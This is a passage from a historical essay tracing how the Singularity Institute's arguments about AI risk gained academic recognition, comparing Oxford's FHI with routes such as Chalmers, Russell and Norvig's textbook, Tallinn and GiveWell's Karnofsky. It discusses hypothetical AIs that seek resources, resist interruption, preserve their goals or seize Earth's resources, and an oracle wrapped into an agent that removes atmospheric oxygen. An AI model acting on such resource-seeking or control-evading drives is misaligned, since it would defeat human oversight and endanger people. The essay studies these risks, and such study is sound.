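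Bostrom also weakened claims that he and others had made too strongly. In 2003 he had written that an AI with a friendly top goal could be relied on to stay friendly, because a being that cares about you also wants to go on caring. By 2012 he had listed exceptions. An agent might change its goals to win the trust of trading partners, to please or frustrate others who care what its goals are, to become a different sort of agent, or to free the storage taken up by a part of its goals that it will hardly ever use. He also objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug like hunger. Most people in a modern state have reason to fill out a tax return, for example, but they have no drive to do it.

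One footnote shows what this care achieved. Even an AI with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, has a reason to keep working after it has made them if it maximises the probability that its goal is met, loses nothing by using more resources, and has no better use of its time. It can check the paperclips again, then build better equipment for checking them. Each check is worth less than the last but still more than doing nothing. The footnote turns a vague worry about literal-minded machines into a claim with stated conditions, and a critic can then ask whether a real system would meet them.

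"Revised" best describes what Bostrom did here. He adopted SI's conclusion and gave it a better argument. He credited his sources, citing the SI authors Yudkowsky, Shulman, Dewey and Peter de Blanc, and thanked Muehlhauser and three anonymous referees.

Those referees provided the kind of outside check that SI's own web texts had lacked. The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible. Bostrom said it did not settle how easy it would be to give a real system any particular goal, and he referred readers to "preliminary notes" by Dewey and Yudkowsky on that problem. He thought a goal like calculating pi was "probably technically easier" to install than a concern for human welfare, but he did not argue the point at length. The convergence thesis applies only to agents, so it does not answer Karnofsky, who would question the assumption that a very capable system must be an agent. The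 paper gave readers good grounds for more confidence in steps three and four of the case for AI risk, but no new grounds for expecting human-level AI soon or for expecting it to improve itself quickly.

### Whether to build a system that only answers questions

Some people who accept the danger suggest a cautious design, an AI that only answers questions. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry *Oracle AI*, Bostrom was the first to propose that name for it. Yudkowsky thought the idea promised more than it could deliver. In the Alignment Forum's version of *Oracle AI*, his objection is that few of the many things a system could believe are true, so it has to select the true ones, and a process that selects for true beliefs is already an optimiser with a goal. By Bostrom's convergence thesis, such a system would have reason to seek more computers and fewer interruptions, because both would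 help it find better answers.

Yudkowsky discussed oracle AI in a 2008 post, *Dreams of Friendliness*. A reader asked whether it might still be worth making the first Friendly AI an oracle, or whether that would be like adding "another two bits of safety" to the fifty that a proper theory provides. Yudkowsky replied that he returned to the idea about once a year, because Bostrom took it seriously, and tried to work out how much protection it would really give.

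In the reader's question, each bit of safety halves the chance of disaster. Fifty bits reduce it to about one in 10<sup>15</sup>, so two more would make no noticeable difference. But suppose that no theory exists when somebody is ready to build the machine, and that the chance of disaster is 40%. Two bits would then reduce it to 10%, and would be the most valuable protection available. An oracle's value thus depends on whether one expects the theory to arrive in time. It also depends on whether an oracle without the theory would provide even two bits. Yudkowsky had reason to doubt this, since the oracle would still be an optimiser with a goal that somebody had to get right.

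Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) devoted *Thinking inside the box* to the option of an Oracle AI. They concluded that it "might be safer than unrestricted AI" but remained potentially dangerous, and that making a superintelligent system safe in general had proved "considerably harder than expected". They thanked Yudkowsky, Salamon, Shulman and Hanson for their help.

Here FHI revised SI's position, though modestly. All three authors shared Yudkowsky's main belief, that an AI which only answers questions could still cause a catastrophe. They differed from him in treating a partial, second-best safeguard as worth careful study, while SI put nearly all its hopes in one solution. This difference gives some support to the view that FHI was an independent judge. Yet Yudkowsky's remark shows that the two sides had been discussing the disagreement amicably for at least four years, and SI's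 people had read and commented on FHI's version before it appeared in a journal.

### Whether a small team should build Friendly AI

SI's boldest idea was that if somebody was going to set off an intelligence explosion, people who understood the danger should build a Friendly AI first. In an October 2013 conversation with Karnofsky and others, which MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not expect that to change, "so our mission: just go do it". The plan was to gather people who could map all the theoretical problems between the present and a working Friendly AI.

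FHI never took up this mission. It had no programme to build an AI, and its researchers wrote for academics and officials who might influence those who did. Hanson, Armstrong and Bostrom also gave reasons to doubt the mission. If powerful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community, as Hanson's account of Engelbart suggests, a small team working apart from that community is badly placed to build the most powerful tool of all. Armstrong and Bostrom raised a different worry in a 2013 report on AI development races, written with SI's Shulman. In their model, each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and adding a team can make a disaster more likely. A well-meaning newcomer would need to be careful enough, or far enough ahead, to make up for the extra pressure it put on the other teams.

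Bostrom's position was less clear. In 2003 he warned that the makers of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves, and he thought at least all humans should get a significant share of the benefits. This limits whom the machine should serve but leaves open who should build it. In the same paper he recommended developing superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect humanity from other dangers, such as nanotechnology in the wrong hands. Both views are compatible with a small, careful team building it. FHI rejected SI's mission in practice, but Bostrom does not argue directly against it in any of these texts.

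### How far anyone can trust the forecasts

By 2012 Bostrom's early estimates had provided a small test of AI forecasting. He was right about hardware: in a postscript of October 2005, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, passing Moravec's figure for the brain within the range he had given eight years before. His software forecast did less well. In 1997 he had offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years, until 2012, to learn enough about the brain to copy its basic methods. He reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI by 2005 and no major one by 2008. In 2008 he also explained that he had meant only to set out the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put its probability below 50%.

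Armstrong and Sotala examined the problem more widely in the 2012 paper that SI's newsletter announced. They used 257 predictions about AI that people working for SI had collected, 95 of which gave a date. Many of the dates were fifteen to twenty-five years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts, and recent forecasts were similar to old ones that had already failed. One would expect this pattern if forecasters were choosing dates near enough to matter but far enough away that nobody would soon hold them to their predictions. Armstrong and Sotala advised much wider margins of uncertainty, and more trust in forecasts that break the question into parts that somebody can check. Bostrom's hardware estimate did this, but his guess about neuroscience did not.

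Their work revised the first of the five steps, the claim that human-level AI may come this century, by making it less precise. It did not refute the claim, since bad forecasts are no evidence that AI is far away. It is also a poor example of Oxford correcting SI, because the two institutes became more cautious together. One of the two authors worked with SI, SI supplied the data, and SI's own writers had by then retreated to phrases like "a substantial chance" before 2100.

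### What *Superintelligence* took, changed and credited

Bostrom brought these ideas together in *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014), which openly took a good deal from SI's authors. The chapter on choosing an AI's goals discusses at length Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", under which the AI would do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, so far as their wishes agreed. The chapter on giving a machine values draws on Dewey's work on systems that learn what to value. Bostrom thanked Yudkowsky, Salamon, Shulman and Muehlhauser in a long list that also includes well-known AI researchers and philosophers.

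In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom mostly revised SI's ideas by adding alternatives. He compared Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI's goal with others, such as building an AI that does whatever is morally right, and discussed the risks of each. He considered slow, moderate and fast transitions to superintelligence, lasting decades, months or days, although he thought a slow one improbable. A chapter on a world with many competing digital minds owes much to Hanson. Bostrom also warned in the preface that many of the book's points were "probably wrong", a kind of warning that is hard to find in SI's early texts.

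Bostrom also tried to improve the argument about speed, and his contribution was substantive. He wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence rises as the design effort that goes into improving it, divided by how strongly the system resists improvement. The formula can't predict that rate by itself, but it identifies what needs to be measured. He used the history of hardware as evidence. According to Harris, who summarised a critique of the argument by the philosopher David Thorstad, Bostrom claimed that roughly constant design effort had doubled capacity every 18 months.

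If hardware capacity *C* doubles at regular intervals under constant design effort *D*, then *C* grows at a rate proportional to *D* × *C*. If machines take over the design, so that *D* rises in proportion to *C*, the growth rate becomes proportional to *C*<sup>2</sup>, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the doubling time started at 18 months, *C* would become infinite after a little over two years. Real capacity can't become infinite, but on these assumptions there would be an explosion.

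Thorstad, who wrote the critique for another Oxford group, the Global Priorities Institute, replied that design effort had not been constant. Chip makers spent ever more money and labour to keep up the pace, and by one leading estimate the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. This is an error in Bostrom's evidence, but it may not weaken his conclusion much. At one doubling every two years, capacity rose about three-million-fold over the same period, so an eighteen-fold fall in productivity implies growth proportional to *D* × *C*<sup>0.8</sup> rather than *D* × *C*. If *D* still rises in step with *C*, growth is still explosive. A commenter on the summary made a related point from economic models. Another participant defended the paper, answering that Thorstad had offered diminishing returns as one of five reasons for scepticism and had not called them decisive.

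One of the other reasons is stronger. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, researchers found that exponential gains in hardware had produced only linear gains in performance. If a machine's skill as a designer behaves the same way, *D* rises with the logarithm of *C*, and the growth rate falls in the long run. The outcome therefore depends on how much better a system gets at designing its successor as its capacity grows, which is very close to the question Hanson and Yudkowsky had failed to settle in 2008. Bostrom did not resolve their disagreement, but he put it in a form that a critic could challenge with data.

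Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book for the journal *Futures*, found it markedly more up to date, clear, rigorous and comprehensive than the earlier literature. He compared it with conference papers such as Omohundro's, journalists' books, and a 2012 volume of essays containing Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter on the intelligence explosion. His review supports the claim that Bostrom earned credit of his own, but a book can treat the same subject better in all these ways and still reach SI's conclusions.

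### One critic on both versions

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants to build human-level AI, is a useful source because he criticised SI before Bostrom's book appeared and later criticised the book too. He had also been SI's director of research, so he knew its thinking well.

In October 2010 he published a blog post about what he called SI's "Scary Idea", that anyone who built advanced AI without first proving it safe would very probably end the human race. He said he had asked for a rigorous argument and never found one written down, so he reconstructed it. In his version, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans, human values are complex and fragile, and an AI might improve itself too quickly for anyone to correct it. He answered that engineers build systems with human purposes in view rather than picking minds at random, and he expected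 them to spend years teaching and testing AIs of childlike ability before anything dangerous existed. He also thought a proof of safety was probably out of reach. He did not claim that the risk was zero, but he argued that SI had given no good reason to call disaster highly likely.

Goertzel returned to the subject in 2015, in a long review article for the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* that compared *Superintelligence* with a collection of Yudkowsky's essays. He found that nearly all of Bostrom's core ideas had appeared in Yudkowsky's writing earlier or at about the same time. He thought the two differed mainly in tone. Yudkowsky stated the ideas more plainly and in a more extreme form, which made his claims easier to identify. FHI's practice differed most from SI's mission on the idea of a small team building advanced AI, but Goertzel found even that idea in both men's work. He thought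 Yudkowsky said openly that it might be best for a small elite to develop advanced AI, while Bostrom left this in the background.

His main complaint had hardly changed in five years either. He now granted that the arguments had some logical foundation, but he thought both men argued carefully that a terrible outcome was possible and then discussed it as though they had shown it to be likely. This fairly describes the gap between the orthogonality thesis, which is about possible minds, and the fourth of SI's steps, which is about probable ones. He also objected that both treated the dangers of machines that maximise a reward as dangers of AI in general.

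Goertzel's verdict is the strongest evidence here against the view that FHI was an independent judge, since he had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky closely and had no wish to flatter either. But SI wanted work like his to stop until somebody had a theory of Friendly AI, which gave him a motive to treat the two institutes as a single opponent. His standard, "earlier or at about the same time", is loose and overlooks Bostrom's 1998 paper. He also compared Yudkowsky only with Bostrom, and not with Hanson, an FHI associate who had doubted a rapid intelligence explosion before Goertzel did.

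## The case that recognition came by other routes

Some of the people who mattered most to SI's standing knew its ideas before they had much to do with Oxford. If that was typical, we would expect people to have first come across the argument without Oxford's name attached. Ideally, their later public statements would not mention Oxford either. We would also expect to find people who were not swayed by a respected university's name.

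### David Chalmers

In autumn 2009, SI was borrowing some credibility, most of it from outside Oxford. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind known for his book *The Conscious Mind*, was running a research centre at the Australian National University when SI invited him to that year's Summit. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) gave him top billing alongside Kurzweil. In *Singularity Summit 2009 (quick post)* (2009), a LessWrong member wrote, "They're really trying to raise the intellectual level this year", and named Chalmers and Hanson among the speakers worth hearing.

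Chalmers turned his talk into a long article, *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. In its first footnote, he wrote that the ideas had interested him since he was a student and that the Summit invitation "spurred" him to think further about them. He thanked six people for comments on the paper, including Shulman and Vassar from SI but nobody from FHI. He cited four of Yudkowsky's texts, three of which Yudkowsky had posted on the web himself, including one from 1996 that he had since marked as obsolete. A well-known philosopher was therefore willing to read and cite work by SI's founder that no editor had approved.

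FHI does appear in Chalmers's paper. He took his definition of brain emulation from a 2008 report by Sandberg and Bostrom, and when he listed the few academics who had discussed the subject, he included Bostrom and mentioned FHI's events. FHI also co-sponsored a lecture he gave in Oxford, but the Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010) dates it to 10 May 2010, seven months after the Summit. In an announcement that the blog Integral Options (2010) reposted the same month, Chalmers called the paper a written version of his Summit talk. He knew of Oxford's work, but by his own account SI prompted the paper.

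Chalmers defined AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as one that surpasses the most intelligent human by as much as that human surpasses a mouse. The three premises of his argument are that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after that, and AI++ soon after that. Each premise assumes there are no "defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of will to build such systems, or deliberate prevention.

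He then defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, so the argument can stand even if the enthusiasts' dates are badly wrong. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He also judged intelligence by behaviour alone, so a critic who thinks no machine truly understands anything can still accept the conclusion. A machine that merely acted with superhuman intelligence would change the world just as much.

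Chalmers carefully defended the first two of SI's five steps, with a looser timetable than SI's. He also recommended building appropriate values into machines and creating the earliest ones inside virtual worlds. He wrote that academics had resisted the subject, perhaps because of its "highly speculative flavor", and that he wanted to bring it to the attention of philosophers and scientists.

Chalmers had some success. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he answered 26 commentaries that the journal had gathered, though the contributors were not a random sample of academics, and Shulman and Bostrom had co-written one of the commentaries. His reputation did not win over everyone. A few weeks after the Summit, a blogger at the sceptical Rationally Speaking (2009) objected that computers already far exceeded the mind in power and speed but were still nowhere near intelligent, so they must lack something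 other than power. Chalmers agreed in his paper that the main obstacle was software rather than hardware. The blogger also found his proposal to evolve AI in a virtual environment "bizarre".

### Russell and Norvig's textbook

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* was the standard textbook in its field. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), 1,200 universities used it. In the third edition (2009), Russell and Norvig gave one or two paragraphs to each of five risks, such as unemployment and loss of accountability, and three and a half pages to the possibility that success in AI might end the human race.

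They saw three ways in which an AI might be more dangerous than ordinary software. It might misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects a nonexistent attack and launches a counterattack. It might pursue a badly chosen goal. For example, a system told to minimise human suffering could conclude that the quickest way was to kill everyone. Or it might develop unintended behaviour as it learned. They thought this last danger was the most serious, and used it to introduce Good's intelligence explosion and Friendly AI.

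Russell was interested in what would happen if AI research succeeded before either institute existed. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, recalls that AI researchers had always aimed at human-level or superhuman machines but had hardly considered the consequences of success. He and Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which raised good and bad possibilities without choosing between them.

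On Friendly AI, however, the textbook did use SI's work. It cites "Yudkowsky (2008)", the same label that Chalmers's bibliography, from about the same time, uses for Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The textbook's summary, which is about designing a Friendly AI, also fits that chapter, so this is almost certainly the text it cites. The best-known academic citation of SI's founder in these years was therefore to a work published through FHI's director and Oxford's press.

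Oxford probably made them more likely to cite him, but most of the three and a half pages would have been there without Oxford's involvement. In the same passage, they cited Omohundro's 2008 paper for the idea that even a chess program might become dangerous. That paper appeared in the proceedings of a small conference on artificial general intelligence and didn't carry Oxford's name. They also repeated the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that a machine set to prove a famous mathematical conjecture might seize the Earth's resources to build bigger computers. They probably didn't choose these sources for the publisher's prestige. But textbook writers have to come across a text before they can cite it, and a chapter in an academic book is easier to find and cite than a long page on a charity's website.

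Russell and Norvig also did not defer to Yudkowsky. They presented his problem as one of "mechanism design", the branch of economics that works out rules for agents with different interests, and wrote of "checks and balances" among evolving systems. SI was instead working on how one system could keep its goal while rewriting itself. Russell and Norvig may have misread him or preferred their own version. Either way, the textbook publicized SI's ideas more than it endorsed them. A reader noted in a LessWrong post about the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* that the third had only surveyed what Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro said, while the fourth discussed the problem in Russell and Norvig's own voice.

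MIRI was delighted to see its work "getting such mainstream academic exposure" and did not mention Oxford. But on the same page it reported that Russell had organised a panel on the effects of AI at a major AI conference in 2013. Sandberg, from FHI, took part, but nobody from MIRI did. Russell knew the work of both institutes by then, and an academic panel was easier to join for someone from Oxford than for someone from a charity.

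### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn's interest in SI began without Oxford's involvement. In his May 2011 call with Karnofsky, he said that SI was the first group to bring the problem of Friendly AI to his attention. SI's staff had already named him as a supporter that February. In emails after the call, he wrote that he hoped to meet Bostrom the next week and put some of Karnofsky's arguments to him, so he had backed SI without waiting for Bostrom's advice.

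Tallinn also judged SI's people for himself. Karnofsky and Tallinn record that, when Karnofsky complained of a lack of technical credentials, Tallinn answered that he had programmed computers for most of his life and could vouch for SI's staff as very intelligent and immersed in the problem. He put the probability of dying in an AI disaster "in double digits" and compared himself to a terminally ill person looking for a cure. Someone who thinks this way will care less whether a researcher has a university post.

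Tallinn did draw on Oxford when he defended SI to a sceptic. He quoted Bostrom's remark that "when smart, smarter is more dangerous". He also quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as the lead developer of general AI at Google, as saying at the Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford that AI developers "really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says". That endorsement carried weight mostly because of Looks's position at Google, but Tallinn could quote it because the conference had given Looks an audience. Oxford's name did not win Tallinn over, but his contact with Oxford gave him better material for persuading others.

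### The Summit, LessWrong and the fiction

SI also got press attention without Oxford. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported for the American magazine *Reason* on the second Summit, in San Francisco, where he counted about 600 "technosavants". He wrote that SI had convened the meeting and that its chief aim was to make sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans.

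The Summit attracted supporters as well as an audience. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser named two people it had brought in: Chalmers, and Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and an SI board member. Goertzel wrote that the Summits had "played a major role" in advancing society's thinking about the future, in the copy of his "Scary Idea" essay on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics think-tank. He had spoken at the Summits, so he was not a neutral judge, but the essay argued against SI's ideas, so he had no reason to exaggerate its influence.

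LessWrong worked more slowly and probably reached more people. By June 2010, readers had asked GiveWell several times what it thought of SI. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) drew its knowledge of the subject only from LessWrong, *Overcoming Bias* and a conversation with Vassar, and attributed its interest partly to how many people in that community thought carefully about how to do good. In the year after its August 2011 plan, SI added about half a dozen research associates and hired nearly a dozen part-time or full-time remote researchers. Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was running the institute by the following summer.

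SI's supporters at that time were pressing it to do less movement-building and more research on Friendly AI. Donors who mainly wanted SI to look respectable would have had little reason to ask for its strangest work. This suggests that belief in the mission mattered more to these supporters than respectability, although it isn't evidence about potential donors who stayed away.

Oxford had some part in this route, because *Overcoming Bias*, where LessWrong's first essays appeared, had carried FHI's name since its launch. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story did not depend on any university, so it is the clearest example of recognition without Oxford. The recognition it brought is also the hardest to measure. Muehlhauser named two people who had come through the Summit but, in the same passage, nobody who had come through the story.

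### The AAAI panel

The American AI profession considered the subject in 2008 and 2009, when Oxford's name might have helped the Singularity Institute. The president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) commissioned a panel of 25 researchers, including Sebastian Thrun, Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell, to study the long-term effects of AI and respond to fears that people might lose control of intelligent machines. Many of the panel's members met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009.

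Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the panel. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. Their colleagues suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention back to nearer problems, such as privacy and criminal uses of AI. They did, however, share a sense that more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted to define "intelligence explosion" better, which is close to what Chalmers did a year later.

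Popular alarm seems to have prompted the study. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said the profession would eventually have had to respond, "given the rising voice of the technorati". He compared some technologists' hopes to the Rapture, the belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. Horvitz and Selman named Kurzweil and the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, and AAAI's description of the panel's task named Good and Vinge. Neither text mentions SI, FHI or Bostrom.

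This silence is limited evidence against Oxford's influence. *Global Catastrophic Risks* was less than a year old, and FHI did not turn seriously to AI until about 2010, so Horvitz and Selman may never have considered Oxford's opinion. The evidence suggests that the Oxford name went unnoticed, not that panelists knew of it and were unmoved. Still, it shows that leading AI researchers could discuss machines escaping human control in 2009 without treating Oxford as an authority.

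The panelists also disagreed more than their summary suggests. David McAllester, who chaired the group on pace and control, told a blogger that the singularity might come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually, according to Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009). He did not need Oxford to persuade him either. Mitchell had gone into the meeting thinking that both pessimists' and enthusiasts' predictions were far off. He told the *Times* that the meeting made him want to speak out more, particularly about the vast amounts of personal data companies and governments were collecting. *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012) reprinted the findings in a Springer volume, and a commentator added that "no one need cry in the wilderness for help on this", because more and more people would become involved, mostly for happy reasons.

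### Researchers who knew of the academic interest

Clearer evidence would come from AI researchers who knew that a famous university took the risk seriously but dismissed it themselves. Goertzel is the best example, since he kept his main objection to SI after reading Bostrom's book. But he was trying to build the kind of system that both institutes feared, so he was probably about as hard to persuade as anyone.

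The philosopher Huw Price, of Cambridge University, wrote in the *New York Times* in January 2013 that the possible dangers of the singularity deserved study. The same day, Dechter (2013) replied in *Is AI scary?*, a post on a research group's blog, that he was "not remotely worried". He had been working on an AI algorithm for many months, and his daily experience of how little such programs could do evidently influenced him more than Price's professorship. Because Price was at Cambridge, the episode is only indirect evidence about Oxford. It suggests that researchers with direct experience of AI trusted that experience over a philosopher's affiliation, and that any university's name would have had more influence on people without such experience.

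### How much the receptive few can show

A defender of the first answer can accept nearly all of this and reply that these people were unusually easy to interest. Chalmers had been drawn to the ideas as a student and was eminent enough to write about them without risking his career. Russell had been asking the same question since the 1990s. Tallinn was rich, had spent his life programming and needed nobody's approval. People who bought tickets to a Singularity Summit were already interested in the singularity.

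Suppose 1,000 academics come across SI's argument. Ten would take it seriously from anyone, and another hundred would do so only if a university they respected stood behind it. A historian who studies those who accepted it before any university was involved will find the ten and correctly report that none of them needed a university's backing. That backing would still have raised the number who took the argument seriously from 10 to 110. The cases above are drawn mostly from the ten, so they show that Oxford was unnecessary for some important people but are very little evidence about the rest.

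Still, the first few people to take up an idea can lend it their own reputations. Some of the hundred might listen to Chalmers, of the Australian National University, or accept the subject because it was in Russell and Norvig, their students' textbook. For them, either name would serve as well as Oxford's. The idea might have needed a respected name, but not Oxford's in particular. The AAAI panel was closer to a sample of ordinary AI researchers, but it met before Chalmers had spoken at the Summit, so it can't show whether his name would have been enough.

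Oxford's name was harder to replace when it came to careers. Chalmers could make the subject respectable enough for a journal symposium, and Tallinn could help pay SI's salaries, but neither could offer a young philosopher or computer scientist a salaried post on AI risk that a future university employer would recognise, as FHI did for Dewey and Armstrong. Academics who were privately persuaded in 2010 but still had to find their next job had a practical reason to care about Oxford's name, even if it didn't affect their beliefs.

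## How GiveWell judged the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky had no academic career to protect, so Oxford's name could not help him as it had helped Dewey and Armstrong. It could only have made him more confident in SI's claims or more willing to recommend SI to donors. When GiveWell's readers asked about SI, he usually gave his reasons in writing, so we can look for Oxford's influence on one outsider over about nine years.

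### Early doubts

In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky recalled first hearing SI's ideas in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. He met people including Vassar and Shulman, who pointed him to an essay in which Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk is the best way to do good. Karnofsky thought the essay was a good example of what was wrong with the whole circle, because it used simple logic to reach an extraordinary conclusion in about five pages, without deep investigation. When he tried such arguments on his friends, they generally found them crazy but hard to refute.

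Karnofsky also read *Overcoming Bias* and enjoyed it. But he doubted the people around it, mainly because they had no impressive accomplishments, associations or endorsements. He was recalling this nine years later, but if his account is right, he either hadn't noticed FHI's name on the blog or didn't think it counted.

In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame many people laughed off the subject, but he did not think SI was a strong choice for a donor. A reader suggested in the comments that no ordinary charity could compete with one that reduced existential risk even slightly. Karnofsky accepted this in principle but saw "an enormous gulf" between it and supporting any actual charity. He refused to act on what Yudkowsky had named Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so vast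 that even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify handing over the wallet.

Nick Beckstead, who later worked at FHI, replied by comparing existential risk to voting. In some American swing states, one vote had roughly a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and few people would call voting a case of Pascal's mugging. The same chance of reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, about seven of the seven billion people then alive. Karnofsky answered that small probabilities did not bother him. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but he had no basis for any figure about SI. A respected institution might have given him that basis, but neither man mentioned Oxford.

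In February 2011, Karnofsky told SI's staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI would be an existential risk. He suspected that their work would not help, but he gave this intuition little weight because he knew so little about AI. He looked instead to people who should be better able to judge. The famous ones mostly ignored SI, and those he knew personally tended to share his doubts.

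He suggested things that would impress him, such as patents, products that could sell, and publications. SI had publications, but they were in philosophy, which he thought "of questionable relevance". FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, so most of what it could add to SI's record was more philosophy, which would have done little to meet his objection.

SI's staff explained that they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had been creating a programming language called Flare, which might have impressed outsiders, but he dropped it when he decided it was the wrong problem. Karnofsky thought this reasonable but said that, as an outsider, he would wait for the achievements. He thought his best next step was to talk to Tallinn, who, according to SI's staff, had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to SI's ideas and had found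 none.

### The exchange with Tallinn

In the edited record that Karnofsky and Tallinn published, Karnofsky did not respond to Tallinn's quotations from Bostrom and from Looks, who worked at Google and admired Yudkowsky. Instead, he asked how anyone could build safety tools for a technology that did not exist yet, and compared this to designing Facebook before the Internet.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Tallinn said that working on AI safety was like trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what they imagined that their attempts to defuse it would set it off. Karnofsky added that none of them knew anything about bombs, and that a bomb squad might or might not be on its way.

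Karnofsky and Tallinn continued by email for more than a month, mostly debating whether a very capable AI had to act in the world. Karnofsky imagined a system that worked like Google Maps. A user would give it a goal, and it would predict the outcome of every possible action, score each outcome, and report the best action. Tallinn objected that a short extra program could turn this system into an agent. The program could repeatedly query the system for which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and then send that data.

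Karnofsky agreed that the system would be enormously dangerous, but mainly because a greedy or malicious person might use it to take over the world. Research on Friendly AI would not help, because such a person would ignore it. Tallinn summarized Karnofsky as claiming that three things were almost certain: the first very capable AI would be of the Google Maps kind, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to build a more dangerous kind. Tallinn thought the chance of all three was below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky said that the summary was not exactly his view but that it captured his main intuitions.

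Tallinn also used a classification from Bostrom's forthcoming book. Bostrom distinguished oracles, which answer questions, from genies, which carry out requests, and sovereigns, which pursue an open-ended task in the world. Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to turn the Google Maps system into a genie or a sovereign, and Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." Karnofsky dealt with Bostrom's idea on its merits, and neither he nor Tallinn suggested that it deserved more weight because Bostrom was at Oxford.

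In the same emails, Karnofsky said that to change his mind about SI, either someone would have to persuade him on the specific arguments or he would have to see "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better than I". Neither a senior admirer at Google nor one institute at Oxford amounted to such a consensus.

### The review of May 2012

In January 2012 Karnofsky said that he still held the views he had published in 2010. Four months later, in a long LessWrong post titled *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend SI. He had previously put little weight on his doubts because he was a layman. After many conversations with SI's supporters and others who understood the subject, he had decided that the doubts were sound and that SI had published no clear answer to them. He made three objections to SI's argument.

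Karnofsky argued that even a Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous. He asked readers to suppose that SI had built a very capable AI and had a formal argument that its goals were safe, and that SI switched it on after a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He put the chance of a disaster as bad as if nobody had tried to make the AI friendly above 90%. He thought the argument might contain a mistake. The formal definition of safety might not match what the programmers meant, or it might match and still turn out to be catastrophic. The AI might also have a flawed picture of the world, and nobody would notice until the AI had already changed the world a great deal.

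Karnofsky did not calculate his figure, but someone could reach it by assuming four such faults, each independent and with an even chance of occurring. About 94% of attempts would then fail. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a LessWrong member, who pointed out that cryptographers still found errors in their proofs of security after decades of practice. The builders of the first very capable AI would not have decades to practice. In Karnofsky's experience, complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way, and SI's plan was to bet everything on an untested theory. SI's staff could accept most of this, since they also thought that small mistakes would be fatal. They disagreed with him about whether anyone had a safer plan.

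*SI ignored the difference between a tool and an agent.* This objection restated the Google Maps idea more carefully. Both kinds of system first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given their data. A tool then displays the result, with an explanation, for a person to use or ignore, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. Karnofsky thought that almost all existing software worked as a tool or easily could. For example, Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, could display its candidate answers and their scores without speaking any of them.

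Karnofsky also argued that a very capable tool might help its users solve the problem of Friendly AI, making SI's earlier work on it obsolete. He answered several objections he had heard. Some people said that an AI would have to rewrite itself to become very capable and would become an agent on the way, but he replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of improvements, stop, and still be a tool. Others said that a tool would need to gather data, which is a kind of action, but he answered that it could work from the data it had and recommend collecting more. Others expected somebody to build an agent to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky answered that anyone so reckless would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendly AI, so the world would need security measures against such people instead.

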